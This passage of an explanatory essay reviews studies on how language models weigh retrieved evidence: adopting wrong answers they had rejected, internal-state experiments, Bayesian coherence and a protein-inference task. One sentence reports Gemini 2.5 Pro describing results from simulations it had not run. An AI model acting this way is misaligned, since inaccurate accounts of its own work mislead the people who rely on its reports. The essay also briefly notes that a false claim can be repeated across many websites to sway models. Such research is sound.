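Gemma-4-31B accepted a wrong answer 65 per cent of the time when it matched the mistake the model was already most inclined to make, but accepted comparable wrong answers only 6 per cent of the time. This preference is not irrational in itself, because Bayes' rule also favours answers that already seemed likely. But it means that a retrieved page is most dangerous when it repeats such a mistake, which is likely if the page and the training data share an origin.

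A second message with the same answer added less than the first, and later messages carried more weight than earlier ones. By Bayes' rule, two independent messages should each count in full, regardless of order. Models largely discounted exact repeats, whereas repeated tables swayed the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments. How a model treats repetition evidently depends on the task.

### Rejecting an answer and then adopting it

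The largest gap between recognition and use appeared in logic puzzles where the model must set variables to true or false so that every condition in a formula holds. Finding a solution can be hard, but checking a proposed one only requires going through the conditions. Kawada and Kellis asked twelve models to judge 2,287 proposed solutions that each broke at least one condition, and let the models write out their working. In separate calls, they showed the models the same proposals and asked for a solution.

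| Model | Bad proposals rejected when judging | Rejected proposals adopted when solving |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 72.8% | 95.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 97.2% | 100.0% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99.3% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 97.0% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 100.0% | 97.4% |
| Qwen3-4B | 98.5% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 93.0% | 99.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Ministral-3B | 97.8% | 99.5% |
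| Ministral-8B | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| Ministral-14B | 99.5% | 93.0% |

Qwen3-32B rejected every bad proposal when it judged them but adopted all of them when it had to solve the puzzle. Even Ministral-14B, which departed furthest from this pattern, adopted 93 per cent of the proposals it had rejected.

The rejection rates may make the models look like better judges than they are. They cover only bad proposals, so a model that called everything invalid would score 100 per cent. When the models gave one-word verdicts on both good and bad proposals, ten of the twelve were no better than chance. The models did better at judging whether particular conditions held, with eleven scoring between 0.67 and 1.00, where 0.5 is chance, and Llama-3.1-8B scoring 0.53. Most of the models could therefore do the checking, though some much less reliably than the table implies.

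A model that adopts a wrong answer may have ignored its own verdict or never reached one. The model that solved the puzzle had not seen its own verdict, because the calls were separate. In later tests on science problems, models had up to 4,096 tokens for working before they answered, but ten of the twelve typically used 33 or fewer, so they probably did not run the check at all. Gemma-4-31B did more working, and the more it did, the less often it adopted a wrong answer. The rate fell from 45 per cent with the least working to 21 per cent with the most, compared with 93 per cent when it answered briefly.

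The gap also appeared, less uniformly, in the science problems, which included electrical circuits, heat, motion and DNA sequences. In the 18 combinations of model and problem type where the checks were informative, models adopted between 42 and 99 per cent of the wrong answers they had rejected. The clearest exception was a DNA task in which the model can check an answer one letter at a time. Correctly rejecting an answer on this task made the model measurably less likely to adopt it. A check seems more likely to affect the answer when it takes little enough computation for the model to do it while answering.

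This suggests that developers should make the check a required step and put its result in the prompt, rather than assume that a model will use every skill it has. For the railway station, the system could first ask whether a page's dates are consistent, then ask for the year.

### Information that does not affect the answer

Experiments on the models' internal states show that a skipped check is not the only problem. For the arithmetic tasks, Kawada and Kellis found a direction in the activations of both Gemma-4-E4B and Llama-3.1-8B that separates proposals with the wrong last digit from those with the right one, which a quick check cannot reject. The direction was slightly easier to read in Llama.

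They then shifted the activations along that direction as the models answered. Gemma's acceptance of proposed answers rose from 37 to 53 per cent, while a shift in a random direction raised it by only 1.5 points. Llama's answers hardly changed, wherever in the network they did this. So although Llama represented the difference between the proposals at least as clearly as Gemma, that information had almost no effect on its answers.

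Another experiment tested whether the part of a model's internal state that it can put into words controls its decision. On 60 problems, the researchers replaced parts of Llama-3.1-8B's state with the corresponding parts from runs in which it had not adopted the proposed answer. Llama originally adopted 28 of the proposed answers. Replacing the part most closely tied to words it could report left that number at 28, while replacing everything else reduced it to zero.

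Llama's stated verdict on the proposal did not guide its decision either. Before answering, it rated the proposal correct in 58 of the 60 cases, whichever part the researchers were going to replace. When it gave its verdict after answering, the verdict matched the answer. With the replacement that stopped it from adopting any proposal, it rated all 60 incorrect.

Qwen3-8B gave a similar result. Replacing the reportable part left its adoptions at 25 of 60, while replacing the rest reduced them to 15. But the division depends on the method used to identify the reportable part. Another standard method, which describes the state as a combination of recognisable features, placed much of the controlling information among those features. The experiments firmly show that a model can hold information about an answer, and even state a verdict on it, without either determining what it does. These detailed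 experiments cover only a few fairly small models.

### Evidence that updating improves

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2025) reports more favourable results. It tests whether a model's probabilities are consistent with one another. In one example, the model completes a sentence about a favourite author with Shakespeare or Jane Austen. The researchers measure the log-odds between the two names before and after adding the remark that the speaker prefers reading "social observers". They also measure the probability the model assigns to that remark after each name. By Bayes' rule, the change in the log-odds should equal the logarithm of the ratio between those two probabilities.

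The Bayesian Coherence Coefficient is the correlation between the expected and actual changes over 6,460 such comparisons. It was 0.48 for the smallest GPT-2 model and 0.74 for a Qwen 2.5 model with nearly 15 billion parameters. Across five model families, the coefficient rose with the logarithm of model size, with a correlation of 0.91.

All the models still updated too little. In those for which Imran and colleagues give figures, the updates were on average 30 to 48 per cent as large as the models' own likelihoods implied. This underreaction to evidence is compatible with Kawada and Kellis's finding that their models gave up too much of their original view. A model can give too little weight to both its prior and the evidence, and end up less certain than either would justify.

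Coherence is also a low standard, because the expected change is calculated from the model's own likelihoods. A model that rates a bad source as excellent can still be perfectly coherent. The experiment tested only models that had not been trained to follow instructions, and none had more than about 15 billion parameters.

In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) compared models with an exact Bayesian calculation. In their invented protein world, the model must identify which of eight kinds of protein it is studying. The prompt gives the starting probabilities and describes how likely each experimental result is for each kind. The model chooses experiments, sees the results and states new probabilities.

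With reasoning switched off, all five models did badly. By the end, the probability they gave the correct protein was on average over 30 percentage points lower than the exact calculation gave. With reasoning switched on, the three models that supported it came close to the exact probabilities in the simpler version of the task, and Gemma-4-31B identified proteins as well as the exact method did.

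A harder version had no exact formula and required a simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it could not run one, it sometimes reported results from simulations it had not run. Once it could execute Python code, it wrote a suitable simulation and its performance matched the Bayesian calculation.

Filbry and colleagues also found that consistency depends on whether the model is asked about related events in the same conversation. When they used separate conversations, the answers broke basic laws of probability in more than half of the scenarios for nearly every combination of model and law. When they used one conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers broke these laws in 10 per cent of scenarios and Gemma-4-31B's in one out of 30.

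These results show that current models can do the arithmetic, but not that they can supply the right inputs, because the prompt in the protein task states how informative each experiment is. A retrieval system would have to work out such numbers itself for the archive, the blog and the forum. The strongest models that Shao and colleagues tested also became much less exact without these figures.

Reasoning may also explain some of the disagreement between the studies. The basic Learn2Discern prompt allowed only a number as the answer. Zhang and colleagues accepted only the letter of an option and turned reasoning off in the Qwen models. The models in the logic puzzles usually copied the proposal without checking it. All three studies mostly measured quick answers. Their results apply to the many systems that answer this way to save time and money, but they may underestimate what the same models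 would do with more reasoning. Running the track-record swap on one model, with reasoning on and then off, would show how much of the gap remains when the model reasons.

### The comparison with people

In the models' defence, people may make the same mistakes. People often treat related reports as independent, a habit called correlation neglect. Zhang and colleagues draw on decades of research on human judgment, including findings that the order in which people receive evidence can change their conclusions. The four researchers who judged the conflicting claims collected by Ge and colleagues were right only about half the time.

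This is a fair objection to requiring a model to follow Bayes' rule exactly before anyone relies on it, but it is less reassuring about the errors themselves. A model used by millions of people can repeat the mistake of trusting a copied report in every similar conversation, whereas a person who trusts one makes a single mistake. Average human performance is also not a sensible target for a system that can run the calculation in code.

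In the 1970s, the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicts outcomes better than an expert's overall judgment, and nearly as well as carefully fitted weights. This is a stronger reason to tolerate simple methods. If the finding also applies to retrieved documents, heuristic reweighting might be good enough for most conflicts between them.

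When sources are of similar quality, a simple majority vote works as well as weighting them by reliability. For example, if three independent sources with reliabilities of 0.7, 0.65 and 0.6 answer a yes-or-no question, their log-odds weights are about 0.85, 0.62 and 0.41. Any two of them outweigh the third, so the best possible weights always give the same answer as a simple majority, which is right 72 per cent of the time. More precise reliability estimates would therefore not improve any of the answers.

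Equal weights fail when one source is much better than the others, as the county archive is in the station example, or when several documents are copies of one another. They also fail when somebody exploits them, for example by publishing the same false claim on ten websites. The author of a web page can learn which cues make a model more likely to accept a claim, whereas exam results don't change in response to a formula that uses them to predict students' grades.

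Dawes's method also relies on experts to choose the factors and decide whether each counts for or against the prediction. A model that answers from retrieved documents has to make those choices itself. In Learn2Discern, the models gave a site's popularity more influence than its reliability.
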